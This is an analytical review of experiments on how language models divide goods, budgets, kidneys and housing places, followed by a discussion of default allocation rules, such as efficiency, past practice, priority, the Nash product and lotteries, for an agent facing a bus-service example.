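Cookson and colleagues had more success when they stated the goal mathematically. When they defined envy-freeness up to one item and asked for it as a fairness criterion, all three models did better, but their results still got worse as the conflict with efficiency grew. When they presented the same condition as a combinatorial puzzle, without mentioning fairness or an allocation of goods, GPT-4o and Gemini met it about equally well however strong the conflict was, but Claude's answers still leaned towards efficiency. The researchers suggest that the word "fair" leads models to mix the stated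 criterion with other notions of fairness. Changing one line to describe the objects as family heirlooms or company machines made hardly any difference.

### When the model receives a share itself

Han and colleagues tested language models as recipients rather than allocators. Each model played one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure, and had to say whether its own share was acceptable or whether it would swap. The researchers asked the models the same questions that 150 people had already answered.

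The models nearly always accepted envy-free shares, but they accepted shares that met only a weaker standard much less often than people did, and the advanced reasoning models almost never accepted them. The more capable models did not agree with people more often. Phi-4, a small model, agreed with the individual human answers 67% of the time, compared with 61% for the much newer GPT-5.6-Terra.

When offered a swap that would help both sides, people accepted less than half the time, while every model accepted more than 80% of the time. A substantial fraction of people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off. Most of the models never did this.

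The wording of the question largely determined which standard a model used. In their written reasoning, three of the models mostly compared a share with an equal fraction or with the other shares when asked whether it was acceptable, but calculated their own gain when asked about swapping. This might help explain why the other experiments disagree, since a mayor choosing who should do the next task and a manager closing a pay gap are also answering different questions.

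These results are weak evidence of how a model would divide a public budget. A model that demands a strict standard for its own share might not apply that standard to others, and nobody in the treasure problems has a greater need than anyone else. The results matter more for AI agents that negotiate on behalf of residents, because an agent that accepts only envy-free offers could turn down a deal that the resident would have taken.

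### A national budget with 72 lines

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) reports the experiment closest to real public spending. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 each divided the social budgets of Spain ($390 billion) and Germany ($1.2 trillion) among 72 sub-categories in 12 areas. Each model did this six times per country, which produced 48 budgets.

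The models gave pensions about a third of their actual share of European spending, and housing more than four times its share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán call this a systematic distortion and suggest that models reflect public discussion more than government spending. These differences do not show that the models made mistakes.

A model's budget can differ from actual spending without being wrong, because the models weren't asked to reproduce existing budgets. If actual spending were the correct answer, every proposal to change it would be an error. But actual spending reflects the age of the population, past political bargains and pension rights that people have built up over decades. A government can't ignore those rights, so a budget that cut pensions by two thirds would be useless in practice.

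The spending areas do not match either. The models had to fund education, justice and the environment, which the actual spending figures leave out. If a model put 25% of the budget into areas like these and divided the rest in the actual proportions, pensions would get about 32%, compared with 40–45% in the actual figures, even though their priority relative to health and housing would be the same.

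The number of sub-categories in each category may matter even more. Pensions and older people have five, health has 11, and housing and employment have seven each. A model that gave every sub-category the same amount would produce much of the pattern.

| Area | Lines | Share if all 72 lines get the same | Average of the four models | Actual spending, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 5 | 6.9% | 15.3% (Spain) | 40–45% |
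| Health | 11 | 15.3% | 18.6% | 25–30% |
| Employment | 7 | 9.7% | 11.2% | 5–6% |
| Housing | 7 | 9.7% | 8.7% | 1–3% |
| Children and family | 6 | 8.3% | 5.9% | 8–10% |

The models may be splitting the budget roughly evenly across the spending lines they are given. Their share for housing is large compared with actual spending, but slightly less than housing would get from an even split. GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9% in Spain, close to the even split of 6.9%. Lines such as care for unaccompanied minors consistently got less than 1%, but the average line gets only 1.4%. An easy test would be to divide pensions into ten lines and combine housing into one. If the shares changed with the number of lines, an official who drafts the spending categories would be setting part of the budget without knowing it.

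The prompts also described each country's problems, including youth unemployment and a housing crisis in Spain and housing shortages in German cities. This may be why the models put money into housing and jobs. Only Claude changed its priorities much between the countries. It put pensions ahead of health for Spain, where the prompt stressed ageing and underfunded long-term care, and health ahead of pensions for Germany.

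The four models differed considerably. Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6%, more than three times GPT-4o's share, and varied by only about two percentage points over its six runs. DeepSeek's share for Spanish health care varied from 7% to 24% with the same prompt, a difference of about $66 billion. The reported significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the differences between models. With six runs per model, the statistic for comparing two models cannot exceed 36, but Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán report values above 500, so they seem to have counted each sub-category as a separate observation.

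The experiment shows that models set very different weights for competing needs when a government leaves the weights to them. It doesn't show whether the models favour efficiency or equality, because judging that would require knowing how much people gain from each euro spent on pensions or housing and how well off those people are.

### Pretraining or later training?

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Its developer then trains it further on examples and on ratings of its answers. If default priorities come from pretraining, models trained on similar text should share them, and developers should find them hard to avoid. Priorities that come from later training are more the developer's choice.

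Cookson and colleagues lean towards the view that the patterns common to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini come from pretraining text shared by all three, in which case newer models would probably keep them. But the three models could also behave alike because giving each item to whoever values it most is the easiest method. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán also attribute the budget pattern they found to training data, because it appears in all four models they studied, but they don't test this explanation. An uneven list of spending categories would also affect all four models in the same way.

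Their own review of earlier research includes evidence for the other explanation. In 2024, Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational systems. Models given further training after pretraining leaned left, while models with only pretraining did not answer consistently. This suggests that the later training produces a stable political position, but the tests measured political opinions, not how models allocate resources.

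The pay experiment offers some indirect evidence. Fish and colleagues compared models' scores with a survey in which Americans rated the political slant of models' answers. Developers whose models leaned more Democratic also tended to have models that equalised pay more, but with only four developers, that could easily be a coincidence. OpenAI has reported that its GPT-5 models show less political bias than their predecessors. Their scores in the pay experiment are also further from strict equality, at 0.21 and 0.23, compared with 0.00 to 0.07 for earlier OpenAI models.

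The three most recent Google models in the experiment scored 0.03, 0.23 and 0.69. If the text that all developers use fixed a model's priorities, one developer's models should not differ this much. Later training is a plausible cause, but the models also differ in size, reasoning ability and probably pretraining data. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give a model the same allocation problem before and after later training, which none of these experiments did.

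Han and colleagues trained two models further on the human answers about treasure. Phi-4 got better at some questions mainly by always giving the most common answer, and Gemma 3's accuracy on the swap questions dropped by more than 40%. So further training can change a model's judgments about fairness, but a small set of human answers taught these models to imitate the majority rather than to tell fair shares from unfair ones.

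### What holds across the experiments

Language models do not share a single default. Most of those in the pay experiment leaned towards equality, most of those dividing goods leaned towards efficiency, and those acting as mayors often achieved neither. The form of the task had at least as much influence as the choice of model, so a result from one kind of problem is a poor guide to another. An agency that wants to know how an agent will divide bus hours has to test the agent on that task more than once, using the instructions it plans to give.

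Explicit goals worked better than moral language. Nearly all the models in the pay experiment came close to the best possible result when given a single measurable goal. Defining the goal mathematically also improved how models divided goods more reliably than asking them to be fair or giving them a caring persona. Explicit goals only help an agency that has already decided what it wants to achieve.

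The findings about dividing goods are the most likely to be out of date. Both studies used models from 2024, and some of the models' apparent preference for efficiency was an inability to find equal solutions. Models have since become much better at this kind of reasoning, so a current model might well construct the allocation that GPT-4o could only recognise. The budget study also used older models, including GPT-4o, which the researchers queried in April 2026. The newest models in the mayor experiment date from September 2025, and those in the pay experiment from November 2025. Only Han and colleagues include a model from the GPT-5.6 generation, and they did not ask it to allocate anything.

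Better reasoning, however, will not necessarily make models' choices more alike. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month and were equally competent at the pay task. Yet Gemini went more than two thirds of the way towards maximum revenue, while Claude paid everyone almost exactly the same.

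## How do language models ration health care and housing?

The recipients in the experiments on pay, paid tasks and shared goods differed in productivity or taste, but none was ill or homeless. Other researchers have asked language models to choose between patients who need the same kidney, decide hard cases about rare diseases, and rank homeless households for housing. Their results differ too. In one kidney study the models almost always picked a patient, while in another most of them chose a lottery. The models received different information about the patients in the two studies, which probably explains more of the difference in results than the choice of models does.

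### Two patients and one kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) presented 14 pairs of patients to nine language models. The two patients in each pair needed the same kidney, and their profiles listed age, daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis and number of dependants. Nine pairs differed in only one of these attributes, and the other five differed in two or three. Each model was given the full set 60 times. People had judged the same pairs in an earlier study.

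On average, 17.3% of people's answers went against the most common human choice for that pair of patients. For the models, the share of answers that went against a model's own usual choice ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A low figure means that a model is consistent, not that it agrees with people. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, tended to choose the patient with fewer dependants, while most people chose the one with more. If 100 hospitals each faced the same pair, human judges would save the less favoured patient in about 17 of them. If the hospitals all used one of these models, it would go against its usual choice in about 6 of them at most.

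In a second experiment, the researchers combined two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits and two states of health into eight patient profiles and compared every pair. The models agreed with people about which two profiles ranked highest and which two ranked lowest. For the profiles in between, people usually ranked a young heavy drinker above an old light drinker, while many models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. Such a rule allows no trade-offs, so no difference in health could make up for being older or drinking more.

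The rules also changed with how the comparisons were presented. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when they could see their earlier answers, but age ahead of drinking when each comparison came in a fresh session. A hospital using either model could therefore get a different order of patients depending on whether it ran the comparisons in one session or in separate ones.

Dickerson and colleagues also tested the models on cases that earlier researchers had designed to divide opinion. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, and less weight to how long the patient had waited. On these cases, the models favoured efficiency more than people did, if efficiency is measured in years of life.

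When the researchers added the option to flip a coin, people used it regularly, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most among the models, though still much less than people. The results were similar when the option was instead "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information".

Further training on human decisions helped the models predict them, but a simpler method did about as well. The researchers took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four open models on the first 30 and tested them on the last ten. Training raised the share of decisions that the best model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted correctly from 58% to 77%, or from 45% to 66% when people could also choose to flip a coin. A decision tree, which is a simple set of branching rules, scored 78% and 64%, and officials can check such rules far more easily than a language model. No method that uses only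 information about the patients can reach 100%, because people disagree about the same patients.

The trained models also began to flip coins roughly as often as people did, but often in different cases. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

### Blame without consequences

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked whether a patient's responsibility for an illness should count. They tested 19 configurations of 12 models, running seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning. In each case, two patients need the same kidney and differ only in that one drank heavily, smoked or used drugs. Human answers came from an earlier study with the same questions.

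| Question about patient B | Scale | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the behaviour? | 1–5 | 4.43 | 4.42 |
| Responsible for the organ failure? | 1–5 | 3.76 | 3.94 |
| Responsible for not getting the kidney? | 1–5 | 3.37 | 3.56 |
| At fault if the kidney goes to A because of the behaviour? | 1–7 | 2.90 | 4.84 |
| Unfair to decide on the basis of the behaviour? | 1–7 | 5.61 | 3.90 |
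| Who should get the kidney? "Decide randomly" | % | 83% | 29% |

Models and people blamed B almost equally for the behaviour, but 68% of people gave the kidney to A, while the models mostly chose a lottery. Llama 4 Scout, however, almost always chose A and never chose a lottery. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern, but it gave the kidney to B about 20% of the time, compared with 3% for people.

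In these cases, B has stopped the harmful behaviour, and a doctor expects B to recover as well and live as long as A, so a lottery gives up no expected years of life. The models and the human majority disagreed about whether people who contributed to their own illness have a weaker claim. The answers therefore don't show how many years of life the models would give up to give two patients equal chances.

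In a variant about hip replacements, smoking did not cause the illness but raised the risk of infection after surgery, so giving patients equal chances could lead to more infections. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning had chosen a lottery in every kidney and lung cancer case, but it gave the operation to the non-smoker in 85% of the hip cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning chose the non-smoker in 73% of the hip cases, up from 33%. Most of the other models barely changed, and the average rose only from 16% for kidneys to 23% for hips, which could be chance.

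The models' judgments also depended much more than people's on whether B could have known the behaviour was dangerous. When B had no easy way to learn this, the models' average rating of B's responsibility for the behaviour fell from 6.4 to 3.9 out of 7, and the share of answers giving the kidney to A fell from 24% to 8%. People's ratings hardly changed. Health information is unequally available, so such a model would be more lenient towards patients from poorly informed communities. The models were about as lenient when another person, or an AI agent, had wrongly told B that the behaviour was safe.

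Hosseini and colleagues argue that the lotteries reflect a settled commitment to equal treatment. Extended reasoning increased the share of decisions in which the models chose a lottery from 82% to 88%. The researchers collected written explanations from five models. In 279 trials a model rated B highly responsible and still chose a lottery, and in 97% of these the explanation acknowledged B's responsibility and then appealed to fairness. This counts against the idea that the models overlooked responsibility. But the researchers sorted the explanations with a keyword search, and a model's explanation does not prove what caused its choice. Developers also train models to avoid answers that look discriminatory, which could produce both the lotteries and the appeals to fairness.

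Models chose a lottery less often when each question came in a separate session. They did so in 64% of answers and picked a patient in the rest.

### Why one study found coin flips and the other did not

The wording of the third option explains little. Hosseini and colleagues repeated their test on five models with different labels for that option. The models chose it 79% of the time when it read "decide randomly", 74% when it read "flip a coin", the phrase from the earlier study, and still 59% when it read "decline to choose". The earlier models also had the chance to express doubt, since they could flip a coin and later had several other ways to avoid choosing.

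Newer models may be more inclined towards lotteries. Most models in the responsibility study came out in 2026, whereas the earlier study used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only Llama 3.3 was in both studies, and its answers depended on the wording more than any other model's, so its results can't confirm or rule this out.

The two studies' results probably differ mainly because of the patients they described. In the earlier study, the patients differed in age, dependants or drinking, and a model could treat any of these as a reason to choose one over the other. In the later study, they differed only in past behaviour that had no effect on recovery. Some of the older models' answers support this explanation. In three of the 14 pairs, the patients differed only in how much they drank. When each question came in a fresh session, Gemini 1.5 Pro flipped a coin every time for two of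 these pairs, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 each did so for one.

Earlier answers in the same session seem to have widened the gap. The older models flipped coins slightly less often when their previous choices of patients were visible, and the newer models chose lotteries more often when their previous questions and answers were visible. A long session may make a model repeat the kind of answer it gave first. Researchers could test these explanations by giving both generations of models both sets of patients in fresh sessions, with and without the doctor's assurance about recovery.

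### Rare diseases and expensive treatments

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 short cases, each with a choice between two medically defensible actions. In one, a 35-year-old woman with a progressive nerve disease asks for an experimental gene therapy that might improve her mobility but could cause permanent harm. The researchers labelled each action with the value it served: the patient's autonomy, the patient's welfare, avoiding harm, or justice. The models did not see the labels and could answer only "A" or "B".

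All 11 models chose justice more often than any other value. When justice was one of the two options, they picked it from 57% of the time (Qwen3-14B) to 70% (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B). Random answers would give 50%, so the preference is clear but not overwhelming. Among the four subtypes of justice, equality accounted for more of the models' choices than need did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models favour equal distribution and respond too little to how ill a patient is.

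That conclusion depends on an unusual definition of equality. The study counted an action as "equality" if it reflected concern that an expensive therapy, costing for example $2 million a year, would take a disproportionate share of a limited budget. Suppose a hospital can spend $2 million to give one child ten more healthy years, or to give 200 other patients six more healthy months each. Refusing the child's therapy would count as equality, but treating the others would also produce 100 healthy years instead of ten, so an agent that cared only about the total would make the same choice. The result may therefore show concern for efficiency as much as for equal shares.

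The models' choices also varied with who was making the decision. The odds that three GPT models chose autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did, and 3.7 times as high when a medical team decided. For the patient's welfare, the ratios were 4.2 and 3.5. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias, in which models favour justice when committees decide, welfare when clinicians do and autonomy when patients do.

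The cases can't really show this, because the researchers did not vary the decision-maker while keeping the rest of the case the same. Of 357 GPT answers to cases about justice, 324 came from committee cases and only six from cases with an individual. In committee cases autonomy therefore often competed with justice, which usually wins, and elsewhere it competed more with values it usually beats. Imagine a model that ignores who decides and picks autonomy 30% of the time against justice and 70% of the time against the patient's welfare. If all the committee cases were of the first kind and all the individual cases of the second, the odds ratio would be

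$$\frac{0.7/0.3}{0.3/0.7}\approx 5.4,$$

nearly as large as the reported effect. The "individual" category is also unclear, since the search terms for it include single doctors such as neurologists and surgeons. It would be easy to rerun each case with only the decision-maker changed.

No people answered these cases, so the results can't show whether doctors or patients would weigh need more heavily. GPT-4.1 wrote the cases, and six reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked them.

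### Homeless households in St. Louis

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested two language models on real records from St. Louis. Between 2021 and 2024, homeless people there answered questionnaires about their housing history, health and safety, and officials turned the answers into a vulnerability score that helps decide who gets housing first. The researchers gave the answers to the models and compared the models' rankings with the official scores and with who eventually got intensive help, such as long-term supported housing.

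Language models are bad at ordering hundreds of people at once, so the researchers asked about two households at a time. They drew a random 40% of all pairs, about 97,000 comparisons for 698 families, and combined the answers into a ranking. Each model produced two rankings this way. In the table, agreement runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, and 0 means no relation. The last three rows give the chance that a household that got intensive help ranks above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.50.

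| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 325 | 698 | 561 |
| Agreement between two runs, Llama | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Agreement between two runs, DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Agreement with the official score, Llama | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| Agreement with the official score, DeepSeek | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |
| Predicting who got help, official score | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
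| Predicting who got help, Llama | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Predicting who got help, DeepSeek | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.54 | 0.54, 0.51 |

An agreement of 0.25 between runs is very low for a waiting list. If the city had 50 places for the 325 single adults, only about 13 people would be in the top 50 of both Llama runs, compared with eight if both lists were random. The questions that most influenced a ranking also differed from run to run, and often included ones that people had left blank.

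The models' weak agreement with the official scores is harder to interpret. Researchers have criticised the scores as biased and too simple. Except among single adults, the scores barely predict who gets help, partly because that depends on which homes are free. The prompt also didn't say whether to prioritise the households in most need or those most likely to stay housed, whereas the official score ranks people by vulnerability. A model that pursued a different aim would disagree with the score without making a mistake, but that can't explain why the same model made inconsistent decisions.

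The two models were also very small (seven and eight billion parameters) because the researchers could not send confidential records to an outside company. Larger models might do much better. But a public body with the same privacy rules would have to run its own model, and should test that model instead of relying on results from a larger one.

In a separate test with public data, Pokharel and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-4, which household in each of ten pairs should get scarce long-term housing and which should get emergency shelter. When the models saw only a prediction of how likely each household was to become homeless again, seven favoured the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the higher-risk one. When they saw income, family size and disabilities but no prediction, each model usually answered consistently for a given pair, but favoured the higher-risk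 household in some pairs and the lower-risk one in others. Untrained people had done much the same in an earlier experiment. Showing a model a risk score may therefore push it towards households that look likely to succeed, even if the agency provided the score to identify those in greatest need.

### Rankings that contradict themselves

A model can also contradict itself within a single run. If it puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, no ranking fits all three answers. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using the St. Louis records and emergency department visits.

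Suppose a model has compared every pair among $n$ households, and household $i$ has won $s_i$ comparisons. Any group of three without a contradiction has exactly one household that beats both others. A household with $s_i$ wins plays that part in $\binom{s_i}{2}$ groups, so the number of contradictory groups is

$$T=\binom{n}{3}-\sum_i\binom{s_i}{2}.$$

The coefficient of consistency, $\zeta=1-T/T_{\max}$, compares the number of contradictory groups of three, $T$, with the largest number possible. Five households form ten groups of three, of which at most five can be contradictory. If the households win 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 comparisons, then $T=10-6-3=1$ and $\zeta=0.8$. The top two places are clear, but the last three households form a circle, so their order depends on how the software breaks the tie. For long lists, $\zeta$ is close to $1-4r$, where $r$ is the share of groups that are contradictory.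 If the answers are random, about a quarter of the groups are contradictory and $\zeta$ is about zero.

For the three language models in this study, $r$ stayed roughly the same however long the list was. In a standard statistical model where contradictions occur mainly between households with similar needs, $r$ falls quickly as the list grows, because most households on a long list have very different needs and are easy to compare. The language models' contradictions therefore also involved households with very different needs, and a household could lose its place to one with much less need.

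A model's rankings can be stable from run to run even if its answers within each run are contradictory, because it can repeat the same contradictions every time. Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs in all four datasets, but its answers within a run were the most contradictory of the three models in three of them. Llama's answers within a run were the least contradictory in all four.

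The researchers suggest a small test in which an agency chooses 30 typical cases and has the model compare all 435 pairs. If ζ is low, collecting more comparisons will not help, and the agency needs a different model or prompt. If ζ is high but two runs still disagree, more comparisons should fix the problem. Neither measure detects consistent bias, since a model that always put refugees last could score well on both. The models studied were small, so the method will probably stay useful longer than their scores.

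### Why do the defaults differ between domains?

Taken together, the results do not fit well with the idea that language models favor equality in health and efficiency in work and property. The lotteries for kidneys and the preference for "equality" in rare diseases suggest the first half of that pattern, and the mayor experiment and the division of goods suggest the second.

| Experiment | How claimants differed | What the model had to do | What most models did |
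|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys, responsibility | Past behaviour only | Pick a patient or a lottery | Chose a lottery |
| Kidneys, mixed profiles | Age, drinking, dependants | Pick a patient or flip a coin | Picked a patient |
| Rare diseases | Varied from case to case | Pick one of two actions | Leaned towards limiting costly care |
| Housing, risk predictions only | Risk of returning to homelessness | Pick a household | Favoured lower-risk households |
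| Pay | Productivity | Assign tasks over 30 periods | Equalised pay |
| Mayor | Ability and running cost | Assign tasks over about 100 rounds | Concentrated work on a few |
| Shared goods | How much they valued each item | Work out a division | Favoured whoever valued an item most |

Models equalised pay in a task about work but favoured people likely to succeed in a task about homelessness, so the domain alone does not predict the result. Smaller changes of subject had little effect. Models usually chose lotteries in both the kidney and lung cancer cases, and relabelling the shared goods hardly changed how they divided them. None of these studies used the same numbers in both a hospital case and a workplace case, so the domain could still have some effect.

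The model's role may also matter, because a mayor is responsible for what the town produces, while a participant in an ethics survey has no target to meet. The only direct evidence about roles comes from the rare-disease study, but the decision-maker and the values in conflict change together across its cases, so their effects can't be separated.

There is better evidence that the format of the answer affects how equally models allocate resources. A model can give two patients equal chances just by choosing "decide randomly", but to divide work equally as a mayor, it has to keep track of 12 recipients over 100 rounds. GPT-4o likewise usually picked the equal division of goods when it was on a menu, but almost never produced it when it had to work out the division itself.

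Model generation can't be the whole explanation, because some models took part in several experiments. DeepSeek-V3 chose the younger kidney patient regardless of health, showed one of the strongest preferences for justice in the rare-disease cases, and, when acting as mayor, spread work less evenly than random choice would have. Still, the two kidney studies suggest that newer models may be more willing to choose lotteries.

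How much benefit is lost by treating claimants equally may matter more than any of these. In the responsibility study, giving claimants equal chances sacrificed no years of life, and most models did so. Models tended to favour claimants who seemed likely to benefit more, such as younger patients or lower-risk households. The main exception is the pay experiment, where equality was costly, but its prompt named equality as a goal.

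An experiment could separate these explanations by reusing the bus agency's problem from the first section. The model has 100 hours to divide between two groups, and an hour does four times as much good in one group as in the other. Researchers would describe the hours as clinic time in one version and as paid shifts in another. They would make the model a manager with a target or an adviser without one, and would ask it either to choose from a menu of finished splits or to work out its own. That makes eight versions, which several generations of models would each answer many times in fresh sessions. If $R$ is the number of hours for the high-benefit group divided by the number for the other, solving the bus formula for α gives the implied inequality aversion:

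$$\alpha=\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 4+\ln R}.$$

If α changed between clinics and shifts but not between the menu and the open question, the domain would better explain the differences. If α changed mainly with the format, many of the published differences would reflect task difficulty. Changing the factor from four to one would show what the models do when equality doesn't reduce efficiency, and a version with a single stated goal would show whether they can do the arithmetic.

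A model could split the hours evenly because it applies α = 1 or because it halves whatever it is given. A second test could distinguish the two, in which the low-benefit group already gets 30 hours from a charity. A model that applies α = 1 would then give the high-benefit group 65 of the 100 new hours, so that both groups have 65 in total, while a model that just halves would still give each group 50.

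## What should an agent do when nobody has set the weights?

Language models' priorities change with the form of the task, so an agency cannot rely on them to choose sensible weights when it has set none. The best allocation can also differ from the one an agent is entitled to choose when nobody has told it how to weigh the aims. Even if a human planner is right that the outlying district should get two thirds of the bus service, the planner would overstep by printing that timetable without the council's approval.

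There are serious arguments for six defaults. The table applies each to the bus agency from the first section, which has 100 service-hours and gets 40 trips per hour in the dense district and 10 in the outlying one. Suppose the agency gave the dense district 60 hours last year and the outlying one 40.

| Default | Hours, dense | Hours, outlying | Total trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the stated aim (trips) | 100 | 0 | 4,000 |
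| Keep to past practice | 60 | 40 | 2,800 |
| Give strict priority to the worse-off | 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| Maximise the Nash product | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Toss a coin for all the hours | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 | 4,000 or 1,000 |
| Return the choice to the council | Open | Open | Open |

### Maximise the stated aim

In *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) make the best-known case for ignoring distribution. They wrote about legal rules, but the argument extends to services. A rule that moves benefits from richer to poorer people weakens the incentive to earn, just as an income tax that moves the same amount would. If the rule is also inefficient, it causes a second loss that the tax avoids. On this argument, public bodies should aim for the largest total benefit and leave redistribution to taxes and transfers.

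Suppose each bus trip is worth £3 to the passenger. If the hours are split equally instead of all going to the dense district, the dense district's residents lose trips worth £6,000 and the outlying residents gain trips worth £1,500. Both groups would be better off than under the equal split if the dense district kept all the hours and its residents paid £2,000 in tax to the outlying residents. Moving one bus-hour removes £120 of trips from the dense district and adds £30 of trips in the outlying one, so a cash transfer is better unless more than 75% of the money is lost in the process.

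But the transfer may never happen. Neither the agency nor its agent can raise taxes, and without a payment the outlying residents lose their buses. Cash is also a poor substitute for a bus if someone cannot drive and lives where no taxis go. Defenders of the argument reply that compensation need not follow every decision, because legislators set taxes with the overall distribution in mind and people who lose from one efficient policy gain from another. That is plausible when different people lose each time, but much less so if the same district loses its buses, clinic and library in the same year. An agent could at least check whether compensation, such as a travel allowance for outlying residents, exists before relying on it.

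### Keep to past practice

Last year's split has the advantage that somebody with authority adopted it, or at least allowed it to continue. People have also taken jobs and rented homes expecting their bus to run. If an agent changes the split on its own initiative, those people are harmed by a decision that no official made.

The split also gives a clue to the agency's priorities. By the formula at the end of the previous section, a split of 60 and 40 hours implies an inequality aversion of about α = 0.77. An agent should be careful with that number, because the split may just reflect where the depot is.

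Continuing a past practice can also be ambiguous. If the budget falls to 80 hours, the agent could keep each district's share (48 hours for the dense district and 32 for the outlying one), keep the outlying district's hours (40 for each), or keep the dense district's hours (60 for the dense district and 20 for the outlying one). A new programme has no past practice to continue, and a rule that worked at one budget can exclude a whole group at another, as in the housing example with medical letters.

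A more basic objection is that past practice may be unfair. The American health model, for instance, carried forward a pattern of lower spending on Black patients. Someone who defends past practice as a default can concede this, because they claim only that the agent lacks the authority to replace it. But this defence works only if the agent reports what it is continuing, since people could mistake an old split in a new automated timetable for the result of a fresh calculation.

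### Give priority to the worse-off

In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit described the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This differs from valuing equality for its own sake. Taking buses from the dense district and leaving them in the depot would make the districts more equal but help nobody, so someone who gives priority to the worse off has no reason to do it.

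Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, argued for a stronger conclusion than Parfit's. He imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or place in it, and held that they would accept inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off. Applied to buses, this principle gives the outlying district 80 hours. Parfit's view fits any α above zero, so it is equally compatible with 20 hours or 67.

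The economist John Harsanyi used the same thought experiment to reach the opposite conclusion. If someone had an equal chance of living in either district and wanted as many trips as possible, they would give the dense district everything. Their district would then have 2,000 trips on average, compared with 800 under strict priority. Only someone extremely averse to risk would choose strict priority.

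*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group. In one version, four players gathered wood from fields with many or few trees, and the assistant could either work mainly where it would add most to the group's harvest or help the players in the poorest fields. The bus agency faces nearly the same choice.

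Participants who did not know which field they would get chose to prioritize the worst-off more often than those who knew. Their attitudes to risk did not adequately explain this difference, which counts against Harsanyi's account of the choice. They also mentioned fairness more often when giving reasons, and were more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position, even when it put them at a disadvantage.

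This is good evidence that priority appeals to people who set their own interests aside, but weak evidence for any particular weight, because participants chose between only two principles, played for small stakes, and did not choose on behalf of a town. Rawls also did not intend strict priority for small decisions, such as how a doctor treats patients.

In practice, it is hard to identify who is worse off. The district with the fewest bus trips may be a rich suburb where every household has two cars. It seems right to consider people's whole situation, including income, health and access to a car. But an agent would then have to choose how to combine these measures, so it would face several unset weights instead of one.

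### Use the Nash product

The Nash product, which corresponds to α = 1, gives each district 50 hours. For an agent, its main attraction is that it does not depend on units. The product of the two trip counts is

$$40x\cdot 10(100-x)=400\,x(100-x),$$

and the factor of 400 has no effect on which $x$ is best. If an analyst counts passenger-miles in one district and trips in the other, the factor changes but the split does not. The rule also never leaves a party with nothing if it can avoid it, because the product would then be zero.

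Because the Nash product ignores units, it also ignores how much good an hour does. If an hour produced 400 trips in the dense district and one in the outlying district, it would still split the hours evenly. A transit agency that can count trips reliably ignores useful information if it uses this rule. The rule makes more sense when an agent has no trustworthy way to compare benefits, such as those of a youth club and a day centre for older people.

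It is also a less neutral compromise than it looks. Splitting the difference between the highest total and strict priority gives the dense district 60 hours, not 50. The agent also has to decide who counts as a party. If each resident does, and the dense district has three times as many residents, it gets 75 hours. Nash originally multiplied only each party's gains over what it would have without an agreement. In the previous section's example of a charity that already provides 30 hours, this would split the new hours evenly instead of 65 and 35.

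### Hold a lottery

In *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome argued that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to how strong those claims are. When two people have equal claims to one kidney, it can't be divided between them, but giving each an equal chance of receiving it partly satisfies both claims.

Bus-hours are easy to divide, so a lottery makes little sense for them. A coin toss for all 100 hours would give each district the same number of trips on average as an even split (2,000 and 500), but one district would get no buses. If the agency had a single spare minibus, it could draw lots for it or, better, move it between the districts each month.

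Housing places and treatments are harder to share. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues for lotteries in these cases. A model's scores are uncertain, so a strict cut-off treats people with nearly identical claims as though one clearly deserved the place more. Suppose a city has 30 flats. Twenty applicants score well above the rest, and the next 40 are within the model's margin of error of one another. The city could house the 20 and draw lots for the last ten flats, giving each of the 40 a 25% chance.

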